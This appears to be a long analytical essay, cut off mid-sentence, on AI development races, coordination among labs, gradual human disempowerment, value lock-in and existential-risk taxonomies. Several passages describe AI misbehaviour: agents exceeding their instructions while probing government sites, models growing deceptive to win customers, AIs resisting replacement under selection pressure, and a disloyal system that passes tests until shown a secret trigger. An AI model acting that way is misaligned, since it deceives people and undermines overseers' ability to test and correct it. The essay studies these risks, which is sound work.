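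*µ* represents how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If *µ* were 2 instead of 1 in the first row of the table, two ignorant teams would take no risks. When skill matters a lot, extra teams can make the race safer if each knows only its own capability. With *µ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and about 1.3% for five, because only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

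The percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody knows what *µ* or *e* is for real companies. In the model, safety never helps a team to win, whereas real customers avoid a product that deletes their files. The model also assumes that the teams all agree on how great the danger is. If they had to estimate it separately, whichever team underestimated it most would cut the most corners and so be more likely to win.

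### Holding back alone

The events of 2026 test whether developers will give up speed for safety while their rivals carry on. In February Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, as The Next Web noted in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes something close to a textbook competitive trap. It says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing everyone down.

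OpenAI has nonetheless paused training of its newest models twice. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the first pause came in July, after a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, and the second in September, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. Both times the company was responding to an embarrassing incident and to pressure from lawmakers. These gave it reasons to stop regardless of what its rivals were doing, so the pauses are weak evidence of whether it would hold back before anything had gone wrong.

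Anthropic's delay is a better test, because no incident prompted it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and to make the model pursue its developers' intentions more reliably. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to safety-related work. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

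Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks that is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep working during the delay. If he is right, the delay benefits the world very little, but Anthropic also probably loses much less than six weeks of its lead. The delay is therefore weak evidence that a company will sacrifice its position for safety.

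Outsiders also can't easily check how much a company is giving up. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a generation of models and would have spent the following weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a blatant deception.

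Anthropic will also try out a waiting period. For 14 days after training each new frontier model, it won't use that model for research into making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate what such rules would achieve, as Lifland had done. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.)

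| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | About 2 months later, for 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months later, for 60 to 90 days | 126 days later |

The effects are small because researchers keep using the best model already available, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and none of these measures comes close to that. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow to about 85. A panel of forecasters was a little more hopeful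 about collective action. Oscar, in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, reports that they gave deliberate slowing about a one in five chance of causing a delay of a year or more in the arrival of AI that outperforms top experts.

Roger Dearnaley, another reader of StanislavKrym's post, argues against stopping alone with a numerical example. Suppose a developer thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds powerful AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a competitor does. Stopping alone then makes a good outcome less likely. But every developer can make this calculation with itself as the careful one, and most of them must be wrong. This kind of distrust works much like enmity in the race model, and it also gives people who care about safety a reason to race.

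Amodei makes a more optimistic argument, which he calls the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This resembles Vogel's California effect, with recruits in place of car buyers. It seems most likely to work for practices that outsiders can see and that cost little. Amodei admits that competition also drives a race to the bottom, and that being the leading company makes his strategy work better but also speeds up the whole field.

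### Agreeing on a limit

Developers could instead slow down together. On 12 September Amodei asked the whole industry to do so in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). By that night, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026).

Six days later, subscribers to AI chatbots sued. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports their claim that these public statements amounted to an illegal pact among competitors. Fining defectors can end a prisoner's dilemma, but antitrust law could instead punish these companies for cooperating. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work needn't wait for one.

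The US government has done more to help companies watch one another than to slow them down. On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei says that it recommends steps similar to his own proposal, in which independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), reports that six companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Auditors can check whether a company keeps its promises, but the company can still withdraw a voluntary promise, as Japan openly withdrew from the naval treaty. Condon reports that shortly before the accord, President Trump told journalists that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China. That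 same week he and President Xi had agreed to share information about AI's dangers.

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman suggested something closer to an arms-control treaty, with limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each successive threshold. Downes (2026), in a comment with the same title, thinks this is a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Movable limits can still slow a race, but only if someone other than the competing developers decides when they move.

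A limit also has to be based on the right measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. A lower loss generally means a stronger model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's figures. But Kaplan (2026) argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss alone is a poor basis for a limit. It doesn't capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Developers could also manipulate the figure, or respond to a limit by putting more effort into reinforcement learning. Something similar happened after 1922, when navies that had agreed to limit their battleships started competing in cruisers.

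Sharing these figures has another drawback. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know one another's capabilities take more risks. But an agreement can hardly work unless its members know whether the others are complying, and Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. Companies face this tension too. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Trusted auditors may be the best compromise, since they can look at everything and publish only their conclusions.

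How much AI development needs to slow depends on how long it takes to learn to control superintelligence. Amodei opposes a full stop because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. If this learning takes a year or less, the United States might be able to slow down and stay ahead, since its companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China's. Lifland expects learning to control superintelligence to take many years, so he thinks a deal with China is probably necessary. He would pause American research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer is serious, and would resume only if negotiations failed.

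### An economy that can do without people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation even if the race ends well, AI systems do what their owners ask, and no AI system plots against people.

Like Dafoe, they think that society has served people well largely because it needed them. Voting, striking and choosing what to buy also help, but economies, cultures and governments could never function without human work and thought. People easily overlook this protection because it has always been there.

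Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and most people have money to spend because they do useful work. If AI systems do that work more cheaply, income goes to whoever owns them, and businesses have less reason to produce what ordinary people want. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision will lose business to one that doesn't. People will also stop spending years learning skills they expect software to have soon, which makes the switch to software more likely. In one simulation the paper illustrates, wages rise at first, then collapse before machines have taken over every task, so the early gains could hide the coming collapse.

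Culture has depended on people in a different way. Harmful ideas can spread widely, but an idea that destroys the communities that hold it eventually runs out of believers. Once AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates, an idea could thrive without benefiting its human audience. The paper's small early example is Sydney, a moody, hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on in 2023. Users posted the conversations online, the posts became training data, and models from other companies now adopt the same character with a little prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it persists partly because AI models reproduce it easily.

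Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, and this gives citizens some power even under dictators. Police, for example, can refuse to shoot. The paper compares a state that lives off AI companies' profits to states that live off oil, which depend less on taxpayers and tend to listen to them less. An AI-powered police force would never refuse an order, and might spot a revolt before it began.

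Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to repair another tends to shift the problem between them. For instance, a government could tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income. That would replace lost wages, but citizens who used to fund the government would now depend on it. The companies could also spend part of their growing wealth on lobbying and advertising against the tax.

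In the mild version of this future, people might live comfortably and grow richer while their share of wealth and power shrank towards nothing, just as humane agents could grow in number while becoming a tiny minority. In the severe version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and materials until people can't afford what they need to live.

### From bad measurements to natural selection

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano imagined AI systems that become ever better at improving whatever people can measure. A police department might reduce reported crime without reducing crime, and companies might increase profits by manipulating their customers. Each system would succeed by the official measures, while society gradually lost the ability to pursue anything those measures left out.

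The AI researcher Andrew Critch described competition between firms in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In one of his stories, companies automate their management one after another and trade mostly among themselves. Their human boards can no longer tell what the companies are doing, and no board can slow its company down without losing to the others. Eventually industry uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinkable water. Critch stressed that it hardly matters which company starts, because if one held back, another would take its place.

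In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks applied the idea of natural selection to AI systems themselves. He argued that companies and armies under competitive pressure will hand more decisions to the systems that get results, and that systems which deceive people or resist replacement may spread because those traits help them.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that this is more like breeding dogs than like evolution in the wild. Breeders look ahead and choose the traits they want, and AI developers can choose obedience and harmlessness. They can also inspect, retrain or delete a model that misbehaves. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems which escaped and copied themselves without supervision could become dangerous in the way Hendrycks fears.

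This is a strong objection to the claim that AI systems will become selfish by default. But AI developers, like breeders, only get the traits they select for, and buyers sometimes reward the wrong ones. El and Zou's models became more deceptive because deception won over more simulated customers, though nobody had wanted the models to deceive. Competition also puts developers who are choosy about traits at a disadvantage.

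The objection weakens *Gradual Disempowerment* much less, because its argument doesn't depend on AI systems being selfish. It requires only that firms and states using AI outcompete those relying on people. Perfectly obedient systems might speed this up, since owners would be more willing to hand work over to them.

### Would people let it happen?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people slowly lose power. This is a strong assumption, because millions of people who lost their jobs could still vote, at least at first, and could demand limits on automation or a share in the companies.

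There are also historical reasons to doubt that people lose their influence as soon as they stop being useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in rich democracies are careful not to offend them. Norway was a stable democracy when it discovered oil and has remained one. These examples suggest that good institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and army, so neither example shows what would happen if a state needed none of its people.

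The most hopeful reply is that AI could help people get out of the trap. If everyone had an AI adviser that understood their interests and served them faithfully, it could warn them when they were giving up too much. Advisers could also find terms that millions of people would accept and check that others were keeping to them. Kulveit and colleagues say that making individual AI systems obey is not enough, because each could do as its user asked while society drifted away from what people want. Whether that's right depends on what users ask for. A system that gives a chief executive better advice on beating her competitors might also help her negotiate a way for the whole industry to stop replacing its staff, if she asked for that.

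Reliable AI would make agreements easier to reach, but the firms and governments with the most computing power would also have the best AI advisers, and some of them gain from the race. Much depends on whether people use AI to reach agreements while they still have bargaining power.

### Which losses would be permanent

A race between developers can't last forever, because it ends when one of them builds the decisive system or when they agree to stop, but its result might be permanent. If a badly made AI system killed everyone, or took control and kept it, nothing could undo the damage. A smaller disaster need not be permanent, and it could end the race by frightening governments into an agreement. A winner that avoided disaster might also make its power permanent, if institutions run by AI can last indefinitely.

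The gradual loss of human influence has no such obvious endpoint. It remains reversible as long as people can withhold something the powerful need. Workers can strike, taxpayers can refuse to pay, and soldiers can change sides. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even history's worst regimes relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A government and an economy run by machines could neglect those needs indefinitely.

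Once people have lost enough power, they couldn't escape the trap even if they all agreed to, because the firms, armies and machines that kept the system going wouldn't need their consent. A government that still wanted to give people back their old roles would fall behind its rivals unless they did the same.

Nobody can say exactly when that point would come, and rising incomes could make it easy to miss. The paper therefore proposes tracking human influence directly. Statisticians could measure AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and count how many major corporate decisions AI systems make with little human involvement.

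## Whether an end to competition could last

If people act while they still can, a world government or a treaty among rivals might end ruinous competition. How much they gain would depend on how long the arrangement lasts. Assadi points out that a world government that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time left before the Earth stops supporting life. Complex life probably has one to two billion years left on Earth, so a million years is at most 0.1% of that time. If competition then resumed and never stopped again, it would shape nearly all of the future.

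A government that didn't last could still do some good. It might share out territory fairly before it broke up, and if territory was easy to defend, its successors could keep those borders. Without a defensive advantage, everything it had protected would be open to competition again.

No state has lasted more than a few thousand years. *AGI and Lock-in* attributes this to invasion, revolt, the deaths of rulers and generations, and new technologies that favour new values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could remove all these causes and let an institution pursue almost any goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

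### What the argument assumes

This claim is about what would be technically possible, not what people will do. It assumes that engineers can build AGI and reliably give it the goals they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do. It also assumes that the institution starts out dominant, for example because most of the world's economic and military powers set it up together.

Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution could set an AI system's goals more easily than companies in a race could. Its systems would need only human-level ability. The institution could ban less careful designs, so its engineers wouldn't have to keep up with them and could take as long as they liked over each system. But if developers deploy AGI widely before they solve the problem of setting its goals, systems with the wrong goals might take control first.

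The paper's most confident claim is that a civilisation could stay stable for millions of years if it remained on Earth, since it could simply stop changing. Leaving aliens aside, it concludes that a society that stays stable for a trillion years is more likely than not possible.

### Storing what the founders wanted

Judges can't ask the framers of an old constitution about cases the framers never foresaw. An institution with AGI could store whole minds as well as documents, perhaps emulations of its founders or AI systems that had discussed difficult cases with them at length. MacAskill, in his Forethought essay, compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means.

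The stored minds would have to survive undamaged. Computers store data as bits, each a 0 or a 1, and cosmic rays or faults occasionally flip one. Suppose the institution keeps several copies of every bit and once a day resets them all to the value most of them hold. An error then lasts only if most of the copies flip on the same day. If each copy has a daily chance *p* of flipping, the daily chance of a lasting error is about 3*p*² with three copies and 10*p*³ with five.

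In an online discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden took *p* to be about 1.5 in 100 billion and worked out what would happen to a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) over a billion years:

| Copies of each bit | After a billion years |
|---|---|
| 1 | Each bit has only a 0.4% chance of never having flipped |
| 3 | Roughly two million errors in the whole petabyte |
| 5 | About a 99.99% chance of no errors at all |

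An earthquake could still destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would need several sites. Finnveden assumed that each site has a 0.1% chance of losing its data each day and that somebody restores it within a day. With five sites, there is about a 99.96% chance that at least one is always intact. Keeping five copies at each of five sites takes 25 times as much storage as a single copy. A reader asked whether this would put a civilisation at a disadvantage against less careful rivals. Finnveden replied that it would take few resources if the civilisation protected only a few crucial files this heavily, such as the minds of its main decision-makers.

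### Keeping AI systems faithful

Error correction ensures that a stored mind starts up exactly as its makers left it, but doesn't affect what that mind concludes after learning something new. AI systems that run a civilisation have to keep learning. If their values are tangled up with the rest of their thinking, as people's seem to be, learning could gradually change those values, a process called value drift.

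Finnveden and colleagues suggest several safeguards. For an important decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system, tell it only what it needs to know, and ask for its judgement. It could regularly reset systems that do routine work. A research system needs long experience, so copies that had spent less time on the subject could approve each new design before anyone used it. Supervisors could test systems in simulated crises and look inside them for signs of changed goals.

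Simulations can fail to expose a disloyal system, because it could behave well in every situation its testers can create and badly in one they can't. For example, it is easy to multiply two enormous prime numbers but can be practically impossible to recover them from the product. A system could behave well until somebody showed it the factors of a famous large number, which its testers couldn't have found. The paper proposes supervising any system that receives such an unprecedented input, and getting better at interpreting what happens inside it.

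The institution could also put the same question to many copies and take a majority vote. Suppose that each copy judges a hard case wrongly 10% of the time, and that the copies' mistakes are independent. A panel of three goes wrong only if at least two of them do, and the chance of that is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. But suppose also that 1% of cases exploit a flaw that every copy has. All the copies get those cases wrong together, however many there are:

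| Copies voting | Wrong verdicts if all mistakes are independent | Wrong verdicts if 1% of cases exploit a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 1.03% |

The institution could make the copies' mistakes more independent by briefing each one differently and varying the order of the arguments, but any flaw in the original design would remain.

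A reader in the online discussion described how such a flaw could be disastrous. In this example, a civilisation has committed itself forever to creating as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems argues persuasively for a new design of mind that supposedly gets twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but all the civilisation's AI systems accept it because it exploits a weakness they share. No files are corrupted and the votes are unanimous, yet the civilisation fills the universe with something its founders never wanted.

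Finnveden agreed that any civilisation that keeps thinking about its values runs this kind of risk, though he guessed that a competent and open-minded one would probably get things right in the end. A civilisation could avoid the risk by keeping its AI systems away from anything resembling philosophy, but he thought that was a bad idea. The reader added that whether lock-in is feasible matters less than how much value it would waste, and hardly matters if the only workable form wastes 99% of the universe's potential value.

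Resetting and interrogating people in these ways would also be monstrous, and according to the paper, AI systems might deserve moral concern too.

### Disasters, rebels and aliens

Toby Ord has estimated that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing extinction or a collapse without recovery. If that risk stayed the same, a civilisation would have about a 37% chance of avoiding such a disaster for a million years. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a civilisation run by AI systems would have a much better chance. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten people everywhere mainly because dust blocks the sunlight that crops need, but computers could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the sky cleared.

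Rebels would also have little chance. If loyal AI systems ran the army, the police and the power stations, people couldn't bring the institution down by refusing to work. The institution would have to stop them from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, building up a rival power, or leaving for parts of space it didn't control. In the extreme, it could assign an AI system to watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues estimated that renting roughly a human brain's worth of computing power cost about $10 an hour in 2022, and they expected the price to fall a long way. Their main doubt is about hacking, since a single attack might spread everywhere in a world with one centre of power.

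Aliens are the exception, because they could be stronger than the institution when it first met them. Finnveden and colleagues think any such meeting is probably billions of years away. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will have put all but a few dozen nearby galaxies out of reach. An institution that controlled all of those galaxies by then would never face outside interference again.

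### From ten years to forever

In the Forethought essay, MacAskill adds ways rulers might make their values last, the most obvious being immortality. If Stalin could have uploaded his mind in the 1950s, he might have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself and ruled indefinitely.

Hanson doubts that living forever would be enough to lock in values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he argues that cities, clubs and nations can last indefinitely and still change their values a great deal, and that individuals change theirs within a lifetime. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power only about four years longer.

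MacAskill would presumably reply that future rulers could do more than survive. They might edit their own minds so that no evidence could shake a chosen belief. They could also design their successors, and even their subjects, to share it. A regime whose citizens all sincerely loved it wouldn't need to watch them. He thinks something similar could happen without a dictator. Younger generations may have driven much of moral progress by disagreeing with their elders, and that disagreement would stop if people designed every new mind to accept the prevailing morality. At technological maturity, no new inventions would disrupt the arrangement.

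Rulers wouldn't need all of this at the start. Suppose a world government can make itself very likely to last ten years. It could use those years to make itself likely to last another 20, then use those 20 to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Suppose the government's first term lasts ten years, each later term is twice as long as the one before, and the government has a 10% chance of falling in each. It would need 17 terms to last a million years, and would have about a 17% chance of surviving them all. If the risk instead halved each term, from 10% to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the government would have about an 81% chance of never falling. Any fixed risk per term would eventually bring it down, so to last indefinitely it has to keep reducing that risk quickly enough.

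### Hanson's case that large systems rot

Hanson expects the opposite. In *Will Design Escape Selection?*, he predicts that a world government strong enough to manage competition would slowly rot and eventually drag civilisation down with it. He is less definite in *Will World Government Rot?*, where he asks whether global institutions will keep improving, as some systems do, or decay, as many others do. Animals, for example, grow, weaken and die. Programmers keep changing software to add features and suit new machines, and each hasty change ties together parts that used to be separate. Eventually the program becomes so hard to change that its owners replace it. Legal systems become tangled in a similar way. The emperor Justinian had Roman law reorganised and simplified, and Napoleon later adapted the result. Old firms are no more likely to die in a given year than young ones, but they grow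 more slowly.

States seem to age as well. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) found in *The vulnerability of aging states* that a premodern state's risk of ending rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off, so a few states lasted for millennia. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* gives the sample as 324 states over five thousand years. This supports Hanson's claim that states become more fragile, but only for their first 200 years. It also gives little reason to expect a state to last permanently, since the risk did not disappear.

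In *What Makes Stuff Rot?*, Hanson observes that fields of competitors often improve even while each competitor declines. Life has become more capable because new species replace old ones, and industries improve because new firms replace old ones. A world government would have no competitor to replace it. If it also suppressed dissent, it could last for a very long time in a decayed state and hold back everything else.

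Hanson admits that there are exceptions. In *More Than Death, Fear Decay*, he notes that people can keep a car or a building going indefinitely if they pay for new parts. He also thinks that species able to live in many environments have kept their ability to adapt over vast periods. Because evolution lets individual animals decay, he suspects that preventing rot in these species takes a great deal of resources. Avoiding rot may therefore be possible but resource-intensive, and the first version of a new system that works will usually rot.

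### Does error correction answer him?

Error correction would prevent decay caused by worn-out parts or faulty copying, but Hanson's strongest examples are of decay caused by changes in a system's surroundings. A twenty-year-old program may be useless even if every bit of it is unchanged, because the machines and customers around it are different.

Resetting AI systems has a similar limitation. An AI judge restored from a copy saved at the founding would be loyal to the original goals but know nothing about the past 50,000 years. Somebody would have to brief it, and the laws and departments accumulated in that time would remain.

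An institution could avoid the problem by stopping all change, so that it never had to adapt. That would mean giving up on progress, and if it happened too early, civilisation might not leave Earth before it became uninhabitable. The institution could instead rewrite its laws and software from scratch every so often. AI labour could make that far easier than it was for Justinian, but somebody would still have to notice that a rewrite was due. In a competitive world, bankruptcy and conquest force such rewrites. A world government would need a substitute, such as letting provinces try different methods and copying the ones that work. Hanson asks whether it would be enough to keep global institutions simple and modular, but he doesn't answer.

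His argument gives more reason to doubt that a world government would stay competent than to doubt that it would stay in power. In *World Government*, he says that a government without outside threats could preserve itself even if it was harmful.

### A settlement that stays open

Backups and majority votes would preserve a tyrant's orders as accurately as a bill of rights. More competent government might make this danger worse. Hanson has long promoted futarchy, a system in which people vote on the outcomes they want and betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve them. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he admits that he had overlooked the most worrying possibility, a world government that works well but has bad goals. If people told it to preserve itself and keep them happy, it might block every rival while civilisation shrank towards extinction with its people still comfortable.

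But avoiding these tools altogether isn't safe. If a free civilisation has a 0.1% chance per century of falling under a ruler who makes the change permanent, its chance of still being free after a million years is about 1 in 22,000. Holden Karnofsky points out in *Weak point in "most important century"* that a society that wants to stay open gets ever more chances to change its mind, whereas a few years under people who want to close it could be enough to close it for good. MacAskill concludes that some institutions have to be locked in to prevent a more thorough lock-in, and calls this the lock-in paradox.

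*AGI and Lock-in* suggests an institution that resists all change except from a few sources that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. AI systems could prevent coups and count ballots without favoring any side. In passages that Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill proposes a "long reflection", in which the world would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then spend centuries debating what a good society is before doing anything irreversible. In the meantime it would protect free speech, encourage political experiments, and perhaps stop any single country from becoming too populous. Karnofsky mentions the possibility of enforcing diversity, and even some randomness, so that neither a ruler nor competition could determine the future.

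Hanson objects that any body strong enough to limit nations and hold back competition for centuries could lock in the world's values itself. He guesses that values would converge much faster under such a body than under open competition. He also doubts that expert debate has changed values much in the past. Supporters of a long reflection could reply that the central body should have very few powers, such as preventing conquest and weapons of mass destruction, and leave everything else to its members. But a body with the AI systems and weapons needed to enforce even one rule on a great power could use them to enforce others.

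Elections would also mean less if minds could be designed. If one faction could create a billion voters who agreed with it, the change it favored might be the only likely one, even if the constitution allowed others. A settlement that relies on votes therefore has to control who may create new voters and how firmly they may fix those voters' opinions. MacAskill's worry about designed successors applies here even if nobody is trying to cheat.

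Time limits might help. Finnveden and colleagues note that a society could make itself stable for a few decades at first and extend the period as it became surer of its values. This resembles lock-in escape velocity, except that people outside the government would decide on each extension. But rivals who know when enforcement will end have a reason to prepare for that day, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. It would be safer to keep the ban on conquest in force by default, and put time limits on the officials who enforce it and on any other powers they have.

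## How a permanent trap compares with extinction and global catastrophe

Keeping competition under control for millions of years would take a huge effort and carry dangers of its own. Whether it is worth trying depends partly on how bad a permanent trap would be compared with the other ways civilisation could lose its future.

### Whimpers and dystopias

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) sorts such losses into four kinds. A bang is a fairly sudden disaster that wipes out all intelligent life on Earth. In a crunch, people survive but never reach a much more advanced stage, perhaps because civilisation collapses and can't rebuild. In a shriek, they reach that stage but realise only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, an advanced civilisation changes gradually and irreversibly until the things we value have almost disappeared.

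His main example of a whimper is the erosion of human values through evolution, and he treats Hanson's race for the frontier as a related case. Although a whimper might take a very long time, he thought people might have to act early, because the process could be impossible to halt once it had begun. (He was content to leave his other example, conquest by hostile aliens, to later generations.)

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) distinguishes between extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but stays "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". According to the dystopia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, Ord divides this last category by how many inhabitants want the world they live in. None do in an undesired dystopia, some do in an enforced dystopia, as in Orwell's *Nineteen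 Eighty-Four*, and most do in a desired dystopia.

A competitive trap that destroys most of the future's value is an undesired dystopia. The entry's example is Alexander's society of electric shocks, which every citizen hates and nobody can safely leave. But competition could also produce a desired dystopia, if it changed what people wanted. The entry's example here is Bostrom's economy of unconscious modules, whose inhabitants might insist that they were conscious and that their lives were worth living. The two classifications match up roughly as follows:

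| Outcome | Bostrom's term | Ord's term |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | Bang | Extinction |
| Civilisation collapses for good | Crunch | Unrecoverable collapse |
| A world tyranny rules permanently | Crunch or shriek | Usually enforced dystopia |
| Competition traps people who want to leave | Whimper | Undesired dystopia |
| Competition changes what people want | Whimper | Desired dystopia |

Not every permanent trap is bad enough to belong in this table. A civilisation that wasted a tenth of its resources on pointless rivalry forever would lose a great deal, but most people wouldn't call that a drastic loss of its potential. Where to draw the line depends on one's moral theory. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, might call a future a dystopia even if everyone in it lived as well as the luckiest people in today's richest countries, because a universe built to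 produce happiness could contain far more of it.

### Would recovery restart the race?

A global catastrophe can be terrible without belonging to any of these categories. Bostrom gives the example of a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, which could destroy whole cities but wouldn't permanently end humanity's prospects. The long-run importance of a catastrophe depends on whether civilisation recovers and what it is like afterwards.

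Recovery from a collapse isn't certain. Survivors might find that their ancestors had used up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals, though remaining technical records would help them. If they never rebuilt, the long-run loss would be nearly as great as from extinction.

If survivors did rebuild, they would probably face the same competition again. They would start as scattered groups with no common authority, and their predecessors' treaties would mean little. Different peoples invented farming independently, which suggests that similar pressures can produce similar results. The survivors would also know that powerful weapons and engines were possible, so each group would have a reason to get them back before its neighbours did.

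Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, fear that a civilization rebuilt after a catastrophe would go worse than the first. Shortages or war could push the survivors into an arms race over technologies such as AGI, where a mistake might be impossible to correct. The survivors might also have worse values. Here the paper draws on the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who argued that recent social progress looks unusually promising by historical standards. Nobody understands well what drives this progress, so we can't be confident that it would resume after an interruption.

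There are some reasons to be more hopeful. Disasters have prompted people to build international institutions before, and a small population on a largely empty planet would have resources to spare, though only until it grew back. A catastrophe followed by recovery would mostly postpone the problem, and it might leave the next civilisation less able to solve it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly calculate that preventing global catastrophes is about half as important for the long run as preventing extinction. The figure is that high largely because such catastrophes are much more likely than extinction.

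### A lower bound on the probability

Assadi offers a way to estimate how likely an unchosen future is. It uses his three conditions for preventing one:

*P*(evolutionary future) ≥ *P*(no world government) × *P*(no strong coordination, given no world government) × *P*(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Suppose someone puts these three probabilities at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Multiplying them gives 0.21, so this person should think there is at least a 21% chance of an evolutionary future.

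The calculation assumes that an evolutionary future is inevitable if all three conditions are absent. Someone who thinks humane values barely disadvantage a competitor would reject that assumption. If they gave uncontrolled competition only a 60% chance of producing an evolutionary future, they would get 0.126 instead of 0.21. If the assumption is true, 0.21 is a minimum, because a world government might exist and still let the race continue.

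The second and third probabilities must take account of the earlier failures. If no world government forms because the great powers distrust one another, that distrust also makes a strong treaty less likely. Estimating the chance of each condition separately and multiplying the results could easily give too low a figure.

Assadi wants to show how confident someone must be to dismiss the danger. If each condition has a 50% chance of holding when the earlier ones have failed, the probability of the danger is at least 12.5%. That chance would have to be about 78% for each condition to lower the minimum to about 1%.

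The formula applies only if civilisation survives long enough for competition to shape it. If there is a 10% chance that humanity goes extinct or uncontrolled AI systems take over first, the 0.21 becomes 0.21 × 0.9 = 0.189.

### Multiplying by the loss

An evolutionary future might be good or bad, so its importance depends on its value as well as its probability. On a scale where a future that avoids both dangers is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, an 18.9% chance of a trap that destroys half the future's value has an expected loss of 0.189 × 0.5 = 0.0945. That is almost equal to the expected loss of 0.10 from a 10% chance of extinction.

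The ranking changes with the share of value that the trap destroys:

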